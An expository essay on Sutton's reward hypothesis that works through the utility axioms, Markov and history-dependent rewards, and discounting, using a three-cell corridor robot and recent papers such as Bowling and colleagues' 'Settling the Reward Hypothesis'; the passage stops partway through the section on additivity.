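# The reward hypothesis and which preferences expected cumulative reward can express

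## What the reward hypothesis claims

The reward hypothesis is Richard Sutton's claim that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number, the reward. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. An engineer in this field sets a task by writing down a reward and leaves the behavior to the learning algorithm. The hypothesis implies that any task can be specified this way. If it is false, some goals have no reward that fits them, and an engineer who writes one down anyway has set the program a different task.

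In his original sentence, Sutton wrote that all our "goals and purposes" can be "well thought of" as maximizing the "expected value" of a total, the "cumulative sum" of a "received scalar signal" called reward. He put this sentence on a University of Alberta web page in 2004. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough attempt to work out what it commits him to. The paper also traces the hypothesis to a 2017 lecture by the computer scientist Michael Littman and to the 2018 edition of the textbook Sutton wrote with Andrew Barto. The slides *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022) credit the wording to Sutton and Littman together.

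Sutton still builds on the idea. His talk on OaK, a design for an agent that learns throughout its life, appeared online in August 2025 as Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025). The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has "lost its way"* lists the hypothesis among the design's three principles. He presented OaK again at MIT in May 2026. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) describes an agent that invents its own sub-problems in pursuit of reward but does not name the hypothesis, so the 2025 talk is better evidence of his view. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) are less comfortable with the hypothesis and count it among the three dogmas in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*.

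According to the reward hypothesis, every goal has some reward that fits it, but the hypothesis doesn't specify which reward an engineer should use. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, Dwarkesh Patel asked what reward a general agent would have. Sutton called the reward function "arbitrary" and said it would be winning for a chess player and perhaps nuts for a squirrel.

### A corridor with three cells

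A robot moves along a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, with a charger in C. The robot is the agent, meaning it chooses the actions. Its state is the cell it is in. At each step it takes one of three actions, left, right or stay. If it tries to move left from A, it hits the wall and stays in A. The run starts in A and ends at the charger. Its history is the sequence of states and actions, such as A, right, B, right. A policy is a rule that picks the action, or the probability of each action, given the state or the history so far.

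The designer wants the robot charged, so she sets the reward at 10 for a step right from B and 0 for everything else. The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, so the corridor is a Markov decision process (MDP) and the reward is a Markov reward. She also sets a discount of 0.9, which means a reward one step away is multiplied by 0.9 and a reward two steps away by 0.81. The return of a history is the discounted sum of its rewards. Going straight to the charger has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting one step in A first lowers the return to 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

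Expected value enters once there is chance. Suppose the floor in A is so slippery that a step to the right fails half the time. A robot that keeps trying has a one-in-two chance of a return of 9, one in four of 8.1, one in eight of 7.29, and so on. The average over all these histories is about 8.18, and that is the policy's expected return. In the notation of Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, the expected return of a policy π is

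$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward and $\gamma$ the discount. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher $J$.

Sutton's sentence has no discount in it, and researchers have used several kinds of sum. Bowling and colleagues cover them all by letting the discount depend on the transition, meaning the observation the agent has just had and the action it then took. After $n$ steps the expected sum is

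$$V^{\pi}_n = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\prod_{j=1}^{i-1} \gamma(o_j, a_j)\right) r(o_i, a_i)\right]$$

so each reward shrinks by the product of all the discounts before it. A discount of 1 throughout gives the plain total, a constant below 1 gives the usual discounted return, and a 0 at the end of an episode cuts the sum off there. One policy ranks at least as high as another if its $V_n$ is at least as large for every $n$ from some point on. The last clause lets them compare policies even where the sums grow without limit.

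### What it takes to express a goal

Whether a reward expresses a goal depends on how closely the two must match. The weakest requirement is that the desired policy be optimal. Skalse and Abate observe that a Markov reward can always meet this requirement, at least if the policy is stationary (the same rule at every step, looking only at the state) and deterministic (one action for each state). One way is to give a reward of −1 whenever the robot departs from the policy's action and 0 otherwise. Following the policy then has a return of 0, and no policy can do better because no reward is above 0. This method can make even pointless pacing between A and B optimal, by giving −1 for every action except right in A and left in B.

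This reward is of little use, even though it arguably satisfies Sutton's hypothesis, which is worded only in terms of maximization. The designer has to know the right policy before she can write the reward, and a robot that already has the policy doesn't need it. Bowling and colleagues similarly object to any definition of goals by behavior, because it leaves intelligence with little to compute beyond carrying out a policy that the goal already contains.

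Skalse and Abate have a practical reason for asking more. In a complex environment, such as most of robotics, a learning algorithm rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward also has to rank the inferior policies that the algorithm might actually produce. The corridor shows how this goes wrong. Say the designer would rather have the robot stand still than pace, because pacing wears out the motors. She considers two rewards, each with the same 10 for the step from B to the charger. The first also subtracts 1 for every move. The second adds a bonus of 1 for each step right from A, to encourage progress. With a discount of 0.9 and no slippery floor, the returns are:

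| Policy | 1 off for every move | Bonus of 1 for right from A |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the charger | 7.1 | 10 |
| Stay in A forever | 0 | 0 |
| Pace between A and B forever | −10 | 5.26 |

Both rewards make the direct route optimal. But if the algorithm misses that route and returns the better of the other two policies, the robot stays in A under the first reward and paces forever under the second. Skalse and Abate therefore define a task as a policy order, a ranking of all policies, and say a reward expresses the task only if $J$ ranks every pair of policies the same way.

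Bowling and colleagues start from an even broader set of preferences, those over lotteries on histories, where a lottery is a probability distribution over possible histories. These preferences do not depend on any environment. The environment and the policy together determine which lottery the agent faces, so a preference between policies follows from the preference between the lotteries they produce.

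Matching the designer's preferences over gambles is a stronger requirement than matching her preferences over single histories. Suppose she agrees that sooner is better but also likes punctuality. She would rather have the robot reach the charger on the third step for certain than toss a coin between the second step and the fourth. Her original reward agrees with her about every pair of single histories, but it ranks these two options the wrong way round, valuing the certain arrival at 8.1 and the coin toss at (9 + 7.29) / 2 = 8.145. No other Markov reward with a discount between 0 and 1 would match her preference either. Each wait in A brings the same reward and the same discount, so the second wait lowers the value by the discount times the amount the first one did, which is never more. Her preference requires the second wait to lower it by more. A Markov reward could express that only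 if the state also recorded how long the robot had been waiting.

Ranking only stationary policies would not have revealed this disagreement, because no stationary policy can wait exactly once and then go. So a theorem that a goal is inexpressible means little unless we know which of these demands its proof relies on.

### The claim that reward is enough

Readers often confuse the reward hypothesis with a later, bolder claim. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed that maximizing reward is enough to produce most if not all of the abilities studied as intelligence. The usual alternative gives each ability its own goal, such as parsing sentences for language or picking out objects for perception. Silver and his co-authors suppose that these abilities would all emerge from maximizing a single reward.

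That hypothesis is about where abilities come from, while the reward hypothesis is about what goals are, and either could be true without the other. Every goal might have a matching reward even if pursuing reward never produced language or social understanding in any agent that could be built. Or reward might be enough to produce intelligence even though a few goals, like the punctual designer's, cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that reward maximization cannot explain knowledge, perception, language and much else. Even if he is right about all of it, that would not refute Sutton's sentence about goals.

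John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, a definition that Sutton endorsed in his interview with Patel. Bowling and colleagues note that if one accepts both this definition and the reward hypothesis, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. Whether the hypothesis is precisely true therefore matters to people who mainly want to build agents.

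### Reward as the task and reward as a teaching aid

A reward can define what counts as success, and it can help an agent learn. Sutton's hypothesis concerns only the first use. The bonus for stepping right from A was meant to help the agent learn. Engineers call this reward shaping: adding rewards along the way so that a learner finds the goal sooner. The bonus also changed the policy order, which is always a risk with reward shaping. In their university lecture *Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and Herrmann (2025) rightly treat the hypothesis and reward shaping as separate topics.

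Defining a task is a separate job from providing a signal to learn from, so a reward that arrives once in ten years can define a task even though it may make learning slow. Patel raised the common objection that reward is too thin a signal when he asked Sutton how the founder of a company could learn from a payoff that might come only once in ten years. Sutton replied that the agent learns a value function, a running prediction of the long-term outcome. In chess, taking an opponent's piece raises the prediction of a win, and that rise reinforces the move at once, though the reward comes only at the end of the game. The agent also uses everything it senses to learn how the world responds to its actions ("We learn from all the data," Sutton said).

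The two jobs are harder to separate in people and animals. In the slides for *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) asks what, if anything, the reward function corresponds to in us, and requires, among other things, that it supply the signals from which we learn. That requirement is about a mechanism, whereas the reward hypothesis's looser phrase "well thought of" leaves open whether there is a reward signal anywhere inside the agent.

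### The parts of the sentence

Each phrase in Sutton's sentence makes a demand of its own, and a goal can meet one and fail another.

Bowling and colleagues read "goals and purposes" as preferences over lotteries on histories. They read "well thought of" to mean that, for any such preference, there must be a reward and a discount that rank policies exactly as the preference does. This reading is strict, and a defender of the hypothesis might accept a weaker one, but it makes the hypothesis precise enough to prove or refute.

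"Expected value" requires the preference to behave as if each history had a fixed worth and a gamble over histories were worth their probability-weighted average. A preference behaves this way when it satisfies the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of modern utility theory. "Cumulative sum" also requires each history's worth to be the sum of contributions from its steps, with no contribution depending on what came before. The punctual designer's preference fails this requirement because she minds the second wait more than the first.

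"Scalar" means a single number, so if the designer cares about both charging time and scratches on the wall, she must say how many seconds a scratch is worth.

The word "received" implies that the number reaches the agent from somewhere, and Bowling and colleagues distinguish two cases. In one, the agent can compute the reward from its own observations. In the other, an outside designer supplies it and may see more than the agent does, such as scratches that the robot has no sensor for. In neither case does reward have to be pleasurable. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, reports a 2023 discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas in which the example was an athlete who endures painful training for a later achievement.

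The mathematics depends more on how much of the past can affect the reward. If the reward could depend on the entire history, any preference that can be expressed as an expected value could also be expressed as an expected sum of rewards, because the reward for each step could be the change in the value of the history so far. Bowling and colleagues point out that computing such a reward generally requires a complete memory of the past, which a bounded agent or designer may not have. They therefore ask for a reward that depends only on the latest transition, and this restriction limits which goals the sum can express.

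## What taking an expected value requires: a utility for every history

Suppose the designer of the corridor robot has not written a reward yet. She knows only which runs, and which gambles over runs, she prefers. Bowling and colleagues start from preferences like these and ask when some reward can reproduce them. Much of the answer depends on the term "expected value" and on a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

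### When one policy counts as better than another

In this formalization the agent has finitely many possible observations and actions, and its histories may have any finite length. The notation $L \succsim M$ means the designer likes lottery $L$ at least as much as lottery $M$, and $L \sim M$ means she is indifferent between them. A single history counts as a lottery with one possible result.

In a given environment, each policy produces one lottery over one-step histories, another over two-step histories, and so on. Bowling and colleagues say that the designer weakly prefers policy $\pi_1$ to policy $\pi_2$ if, at every length from some $N$ onward, she likes the lottery of $\pi_1$ at least as much as that of $\pi_2$. Her preferences at shorter lengths don't matter. For example, a designer who worries about motor wear may, after one step, prefer a robot that stayed in A to one that moved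 right. After two steps the second robot has reached the charger, and she prefers it from then on.

This rule can leave two policies unranked even if the designer can compare any two lotteries. Suppose she cares only about which cell the robot is in when the history stops, and she prefers A to B. One robot paces between A and B from the start, and another waits one step before it starts pacing. From the second step on they are always in opposite cells, so her preference flips at every step and never settles. This does not undermine the reward hypothesis, because Bowling and colleagues compare expected sums of rewards by the same rule, and the ranking of those sums would flip too. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, find the rule natural but call it "just one choice".

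### The four axioms

The designer ranks four histories, listed here from most to least preferred. In the prompt history, the robot goes straight to the charger. In the late history, it waits in A before going to the charger. In the idle history, it stays in A for ten steps, and in the pacing history, it goes back and forth between A and B for ten steps.

Completeness means that for any two lotteries, she likes one at least as much as the other. If the late history leaves the wall clean and the prompt one leaves a scratch, she must still prefer one or like them equally. Completeness rules out being unable to compare them.

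Transitivity means that if $L \succsim M$ and $M \succsim N$, then $L \succsim N$. Since the designer prefers prompt to late and late to idle, she must prefer prompt to idle. A designer can violate transitivity by ignoring small differences. If she is indifferent to every one-second delay, transitivity requires her to be indifferent to 3,600 of them in a row, which is a delay of an hour.

Independence concerns mixtures. Write $pL + (1-p)N$ for the lottery that gives $L$ with probability $p$ and $N$ otherwise. For every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1,

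$$L \succsim M \iff pL + (1-p)N \succsim pM + (1-p)N$$

Suppose the designer prefers late to idle and must choose between two coin tosses. Both give pacing on tails, but on heads one gives late and the other gives idle. The axiom requires her to prefer the toss with late. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend the axiom by imagining that someone has already tossed the coin and is hiding the result. Her choice makes no difference if the coin came up tails, and if it came up heads, she would rather have chosen the toss with late.

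Continuity means that if $L \succsim M \succsim N$, then some mixture of $L$ and $N$ is exactly as good as $M$. The designer must therefore be indifferent, at some probability, between a gamble over the prompt and pacing histories and the idle history for certain. The axiom fails if one history is so bad that she would refuse any chance of it, however small. For example, she might leave the robot idle forever rather than accept any risk that it knocks over a child on the way to the charger.

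### Building the utility

According to the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, a preference satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ with two properties:

$$L \succsim M \iff u(L) \ge u(M), \qquad u\Big(\sum_i p_i h_i\Big) = \sum_i p_i\, u(h_i)$$

The second property is the averaging needed to take an expected value, where $p_i$ is the probability of history $h_i$. Proofs of the theorem usually construct $u$ from the person's choices. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show how to do this with four outcomes.

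We can set the utility of the best history, prompt, to 1 and that of the worst, pacing, to 0. To find the utility of late, we ask the designer what chance of prompt, with pacing as the alternative, would be exactly as good to her as late for certain. If she answers 0.9, late has a utility of 0.9. If she answers 0.4 to the same question about idle, idle has a utility of 0.4.

These answers settle her preference between any two gambles on the four histories. Consider an even chance of late or idle. By independence, she can replace each history with the gamble between prompt and pacing that she finds equally good. Late becomes a 0.9 chance of prompt, and idle becomes a 0.4 chance of prompt. The combined gamble gives prompt with probability (0.9 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.65, so its utility is 0.65, the average of the two utilities. The averaging in "expected value" therefore follows from the axioms and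 needs no further assumption about her.

The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. Multiplying all the utilities by ten and adding three would give the same preferences, and by the theorem, the only changes that preserve the preferences are multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. Abel and Ho therefore argue that a utility of 4.3 or a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preference that the whole set of numbers represents.

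The theorem's four axioms allow a designer any degree of caution about charge, minutes or money, as long as she is consistent about it. For example, she can satisfy all four while preferring a guaranteed half charge to an even chance of a full charge or none. Her utility for the half charge is then above the midpoint of her utilities for the other two.

### A reward that depends on the whole past

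The utility puts one number on a whole history, whereas Sutton's hypothesis needs a number at every step. Getting from one to the other takes a single subtraction. If the history so far is $h$ and the next transition is $t$, Bowling and colleagues set the reward at

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

where $h \cdot t$ is $h$ followed by $t$. Write $h_i$ for the first $i$ steps, and set the utility of the empty history $h_0$ to 0, which the freedom of scale allows. With no discount, the rewards over $n$ steps add up to

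$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[u(h_i) - u(h_{i-1})\big] = u(h_n) - u(h_0) = u(h_n)$$

because every utility in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The expected total reward after $n$ steps is then the expected utility of the $n$-step history. This is true for every $n$, so the reward ranks policies exactly as the designer does.

The method works even for the punctual designer, who prefers a certain arrival on the third step to a coin toss between the second and the fourth. Let arrival be worth 9, and let waiting bring the utility down by 0.5 after one wait and by 2 after two. A robot that waits twice then has this history:

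| Step | Utility so far | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Stay in A | −2 | −1.5 |
| Right from A | −2 | 0 |
| Right from B | 7 | 9 |

The rewards add up to 7. Arriving on the third step gives 8.5, and the coin toss between 9 and 7 has an expected value of 8, so the expected total ranks the third-step arrival higher, as she does. This is possible because the same transition, staying in A, lowers the total by 0.5 the first time and by 1.5 the second.

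Any preference that satisfies the four axioms has a reward, and Bowling and colleagues accept that the hypothesis holds trivially in this sense. It isn't quite true by definition, because a preference that violates an axiom has no such reward. But reward adds nothing here to expected utility theory, because computing it requires already knowing the utility of every history, and taking the differences between those utilities gives no new information about the goal.

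Bowling and colleagues object to stopping here for a practical reason, memory, and even the corridor shows how fast the problem grows. Its three cells and three actions make nine transitions, so a Markov reward is a list of nine numbers. The utility has to cover every sequence of transitions, including those the walls rule out, because they define preferences without reference to any environment. There are about 3.5 billion sequences of ten transitions.

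The four axioms do not relate these billions of numbers to each other. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that each history becomes a separate item, and the best policy may have to consult the whole past before every action. A robot in B could learn that going right is best after one history and still not know what to do in B after another. Often the reward depends on much less of the past, and the punctual designer's reward needs only a count of the waits. But Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, about time, to guarantee a reward that ignores the past altogether.

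### Goals with no verdict

Giving every history a utility excludes anyone who cannot compare some pair of histories. Abel and colleagues take this objection from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who discusses whether values such as justice and happiness are comparable. Chang observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Abel and colleagues similarly ask what common measure could compare a walk on the beach with eating breakfast.

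Incomparability differs from indifference in how a preference responds to a small improvement. Suppose the designer has no preference between a prompt robot that scratches the wall and a late robot that doesn't. If she is indifferent, she should prefer the late robot once it is made one second faster. If she still has no preference, she finds the two robots incomparable. A reward can't represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

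The economist Robert Aumann published a utility theory without the completeness axiom in 1962, and Abel and colleagues cite his complaint that the axiom requires too much of the person who holds the preference. It is especially demanding here because it covers every lottery over every finite history, and nobody has opinions about all of those. But much of this incompleteness is harmless. If the designer has never thought about some pair of histories, she can accept a reward that ranks them either way without going against anything she wants. Incompleteness is a problem when she has considered a pair carefully and still refuses to rank it.

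A defender of the reward hypothesis can answer that the robot must either scratch the wall or be late, so a reward that settles the matter arbitrarily does the designer no harm she can name. That answer is fair for a single choice but less convincing when someone later reads the choice as evidence of what she values. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises this problem with the data developers use to align AI systems with human values. Developers generally make people choose between two alternatives, without the option of calling them incomparable. A fully rational person can then look only partly rational, because no single utility fits the forced answers. The paper concludes that current alignment procedure is flawed from the start. That is too sweeping, because forced choices mislead only to the extent that people find the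 alternatives incomparable. But the paper does identify information that this way of collecting data discards.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, use biology to argue against completeness. Evolution keeps producing organisms, such as grass and grasshoppers, that fit different niches, and there is no fact about which is better. They add that an organism's ultimate goal is to persist, which is a threshold to meet rather than a quantity to maximize, and they infer that no scalar reward can represent it.

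Neither point is a strong objection to the completeness axiom. The axiom applies to one agent's preferences over its own histories, so the lack of a ranking between grass and grasshoppers doesn't make the preferences of either incomplete. A threshold also allows a complete ranking. If every history in which the organism survives long enough to reproduce has a utility of 1 and every other history has a utility of 0, any two lotteries can be compared by the probability that the organism survives that long. Hamidi and Deacon's stronger argument is that goals with hard limits, such as gathering food within a risk budget, can violate independence.

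### Choices that violate independence

The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. In a version that fits the corridor, the designer first chooses between a late robot for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of a prompt robot and a 20% chance of an idle one. She takes the certain option. She then chooses between a 25% chance of a late robot and a 20% chance of a prompt one, with an idle robot otherwise in both cases. This time she takes the 20% chance of a prompt robot, reasoning that the odds are poor either way and she may as well try for the better result.

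Many people choose like this when the prizes are sums of money, but no utility function fits both choices. If idle has a utility of 0 and prompt has a utility of 1, the first choice implies that late has a utility above 0.8. The second implies that a quarter of late's utility is less than 0.2, so late's utility is below 0.8. The two choices together violate independence because each option in the second pair is the matching option in the first pair mixed with a 75% chance of idle.

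The hidden-coin defense applies here too. Suppose there is a 75% chance of a power cut that leaves the robot idle whatever she chooses. Asked beforehand, she picks the gamble on a prompt robot. If the power then stays on, she faces the original pair and wants to switch to the certain option. Yet she knew all along that her choice would matter only if the power stayed on. Her switch breaks a principle that Bowling and colleagues, in an appendix, call sequential consistency. It requires her preference between two ways of continuing a history to be the same whether that history is one possibility among several or has already happened. They show that independence implies this principle, and they think it is much harder to reject than independence. They are right that it is more persuasive, at least for a goal that an agent must pursue over many steps, because without it the agent will keep abandoning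 its plans.

Another possibility is that an idle robot bothers the designer more when she has turned down a sure thing. Histories record actions as well as observations, so if the agent's own action turned down the sure thing, "idle after refusing a certain charge" and "idle after a long shot" are different histories and may have different utilities. The conflict then disappears, but the reward has to depend on which option the agent refused earlier.

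Independence excludes only forms of caution that no utility over histories can reproduce, such as the designer's two choices taken together. Her first choice alone, a certain late robot over a risky prompt one, is cautious but compatible with the axiom. With the earlier utilities, the late robot is worth 0.9 and the gamble is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88. Abel and colleagues' claim that independence rules out risk-sensitive objectives because of Allais's paradox is therefore too broad as stated.

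Which preferences the axiom excludes also depends on whose random choices it covers. Bowling and colleagues count the agent's own random choices as part of the lottery. If the robot is indifferent between two plans, independence then requires it to value a coin toss between them the same as either plan. But some reinforcement learning algorithms add a reward for acting unpredictably, called an entropy bonus, and an agent with that bonus prefers the coin toss. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) makes the bonus compatible with the axioms by applying independence only to lotteries that nature draws before the agent carries out its plan.

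### Human irrationality

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and Philip Johnson-Laird documented many ways in which people depart from the von Neumann-Morgenstern model. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behavior that emerges in its pursuit, so choices that violate the axioms don't by themselves show that human goals can't be expressed as reward. For example, a chess player who blunders still wants to win, and a utility can represent that goal.

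This reply works for blunders, but it is weaker for someone who makes Allais's two choices, hears the argument about the power cut and stands by both. Her choices express what she prefers, so they aren't mistakes made in pursuit of some other goal. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that their result presumes people can express all their goals rationally, and that the theorem can't show that they do.

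Separating goals from behavior also complicates inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward by watching people. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn that the inferred reward may be inadequate unless the person's preferences satisfy the four axioms and a further one about adding up rewards. When an observer sees a violation, the behavior alone may not show whether the person made a mistake or wants something that no reward of this kind can express.

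### "Three Dogmas" and its replies

Abel and colleagues worry about the use of the reward hypothesis as a starting assumption, which they compare to the role of the Church-Turing thesis in the study of computation. An engineer who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, usually without asking whether it should. Abel and colleagues recommend learning what the axioms exclude and staying open to other ways of describing goals, such as logical formulas or explicit constraints. They don't claim that the hypothesis is false, and they write that it doesn't deserve the name "dogma", since Sutton offered it openly as a hypothesis and it led to many of the field's best results.

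David Abel also co-wrote *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, and the two papers are compatible. The earlier paper settles which preferences a Markov reward can express, while "Three Dogmas" addresses the separate question of whether people's actual goals are among them. Some later work also keeps these questions separate. The 2025 thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* cites the hypothesis in support of reward maximization but refers readers to Bowling and colleagues for the conditions under which the hypothesis holds.

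The published responses mostly extend the criticism. Hamidi and Deacon, who prefer the milder word "tenet", say they are not contesting the hypothesis on its own terms. They also concede that having several drives, such as hunger and thirst, doesn't refute it, because a fixed function can combine the drives into one number. Abel and Ho ask whether the usual axioms are the right ones for goals. They treat rewards as one of many languages for goals, and they list alternatives that can express things Markov rewards can't.

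Engineers might still use Markov rewards because much of their appeal has always been computational. A reward that depends only on the latest step allows dynamic programming, in which an algorithm computes the long-run value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. A reward that depends on the whole past doesn't allow this unless the state includes the relevant part of that past.

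## What adding up rewards requires: preferences that ignore the past

Most utilities over histories can't be expressed with a Markov reward. The exceptions come from preferences that depend little on the past, and three groups of researchers have worked out how limited that dependence must be.

### Memorylessness

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add one axiom to the usual four and call it memorylessness. It requires that a shared past never change how two futures compare. If $t$ is a transition and $L$ and $M$ are lotteries over what comes after it, then

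$$t \cdot L \succsim t \cdot M \iff L \succsim M$$

Their reason is that the current state in an MDP contains everything needed to predict the future, so it seems reasonable for the state to also contain everything needed to compare futures.

This axiom severely limits the utility. Suppose stopping at once has utility 0, a middling future has utility 4, and a good future has utility 10. The designer is then indifferent between the middling future for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of the good future and a 60% chance of stopping. By memorylessness, she must still be indifferent if the same transition $t$ comes before all three. If $t$ followed by stopping has utility −1 and $t$ followed by the good future has utility 7, then $t$ followed by the middling future must have utility 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × (−1) = 2.2. Each new utility is 0.8 times the old one, minus 1.

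The general proof works the same way. For a fixed $t$, the numbers $u(t \cdot h)$ rank lotteries over futures exactly as the numbers $u(h)$ do. By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, two utilities for the same preference can differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant. Call the constant $r(t)$ and the multiplier $m(t)$, and we have

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(h), \qquad m(t) > 0$$

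The constant is the reward. If the empty history has utility 0, the reward is also the utility of $t$ on its own. The multiplier applies to everything that happens after $t$. For the corridor, the designer needs 18 numbers, two for each of the nine transitions, instead of one for every history.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call an MDP with these multipliers an affine-reward MDP. They prove that it has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, provided the value of every policy exists. But the multiplier is an extra signal, absent from Sutton's sentence. Unlike an ordinary discount, it can also be larger than 1, so that a transition makes the rest of the run matter more.

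### The Markov reward theorem

Bowling and colleagues take a different route, which leads to a multiplier between 0 and 1. They begin by asking how the designer could express the strength of a preference without using numbers. Suppose she prefers A to B by exactly as much as she prefers C to D. If she has a utility function $u$, then $u(A) - u(B) = u(C) - u(D)$, so $u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C)$. She must therefore be indifferent between a coin toss over A and D and one over B and C. With uneven odds, she can express that one difference is some multiple of another.

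Their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, uses this device to compare a preference before and after a transition. For every transition $t$ and all lotteries $A$ and $B$,

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

where $\gamma$ assigns each transition a number from 0 to 1.

The formula is easiest to understand when $\gamma(t)$ is 1. A fair coin then decides between a good run and a bad one, and the designer has to put a one-step wait before one of them. The wait is equally likely either way, and the axiom requires her not to care which run it delays. A designer with a discount of 0.9 prefers to delay the bad run. If the runs are worth 10 and −10 and the wait gives no reward, delaying the good run gives her (9 − 10) / 2 = −0.5 on average, and delaying the bad one gives her (10 − 9) / 2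 = 0.5. The uneven odds in the axiom, about 53 to 47 in this case, exactly cancel that advantage.

The theorem takes only a few lines from here. Replace each lottery by its expected utility and multiply through by $1 + \gamma(t)$:

$$u(t \cdot A) + \gamma(t)\,u(B) = u(t \cdot B) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$$

Moving terms across gives

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

So putting $t$ in front of two futures shrinks the difference between them by a factor that depends only on $t$. Now let $B$ be the empty history, which has a utility of 0, and write $r(t)$ for $u(t)$:

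$$u(t \cdot A) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$$

Applying the recursion to a history of three transitions gives $r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1) r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2) r(t_3)$, which is the discounted sum of rewards. Conversely, if the recursion holds, subtracting the equation for one future from the equation for another gives the axiom. A preference therefore has a Markov reward, with discounts from 0 to 1, if and only if it satisfies the four familiar axioms and this one.

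Bowling and colleagues also claim that their axiom is equivalent to memorylessness once $\gamma$ may be any non-negative number, but their proof covers only positive $\gamma$, and the original memorylessness axiom fails when $\gamma = 0$. If nothing after $t$ matters, the designer is indifferent between all futures that follow $t$, even though she had preferences among them before. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, repair this by letting each event either preserve every comparison between futures or make all futures equally good, as events that end an episode do.

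### Where the discount comes from

Engineers usually choose the discount, often based on how well the algorithm learns, but in the theorem it is part of the goal. If the designer never cares which run a wait delays, the discount is 1. If nothing after a particular transition matters to her, the discount for that transition is 0. Her preferences therefore determine whether the task uses total, discounted or episodic reward.

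A discount of 1 also covers tasks that never end and whose total rewards grow without limit. Engineers often judge these by the average reward per step. Bowling and colleagues show that a policy with a higher average eventually has the larger total and stays ahead, so their rule for comparing policies ranks it higher. If two policies have the same average, the rule can still favor one that gains a lasting lead early on.

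The designer can find her rewards and discounts by answering a modest number of questions. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that needs her preferences only over the empty history, each transition once, and each transition twice in a row. That makes 19 histories for the corridor. It sorts them, measures each one against gambles on the best and the worst, and computes

$$\gamma(t) = \frac{u(t \cdot t)}{u(t)} - 1$$

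If a transition is worth 10 when it happens once and 19 when it happens twice, its discount is 0.9. The formula fails if the transition is worth 0, as staying in A is for our original designer. To find the discount, she then has to compare what happens when some other history follows the transition. The procedure also assumes that she satisfies all five axioms. It would still return rewards for someone who doesn't, but those rewards would give the wrong values for longer histories.

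Most applied work uses a single discount for every transition. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* and *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) both state versions of the axiom for that case, with one number $\gamma$ in place of a function. Using a single discount restricts which preferences a reward can express. Abel and Ho point out that a preference doesn't determine a reward until someone has chosen a rule for combining rewards, and a preference that has a Markov reward under one rule may have none under another.

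### Additivity and path-obliviousness

Sutton's sentence uses a plain sum, with no multipliers. To get a plain sum, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh strengthen memorylessness to an axiom they call additivity, which concerns two gambles. In the first, some past followed by $L$ happens with probability $p$, and otherwise $N$ happens. In the second, the same past followed by $M$ happens with probability $p$, and otherwise $K$ happens. Additivity requires that the designer's preference between the gambles stay the same if the shared past is replaced in both by another that ends in the same state.

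Because $N$ and $K$ can differ, she has to weigh the difference between $L$ and $M$ against the difference between $N$ and $K$, and the past must not change the size of the first difference. Every multiplier $m(t)$ must then be 1. To see why, suppose one coin flip gives $h$ on heads and nothing on tails, and another gives nothing on heads and $h$ on tails. These are the same lottery, so she is indifferent between them. By additivity, she remains indifferent if $t$ is put in front of the heads outcome in both. The first flip then gives $t \cdot h$ or nothing, and the second gives $t$ or $h$. In utilities, $r(t) + m(t)u(h) = r(t) + u(h)$, so $m(t) = 1$ whenever $u(h) \neq 0$.

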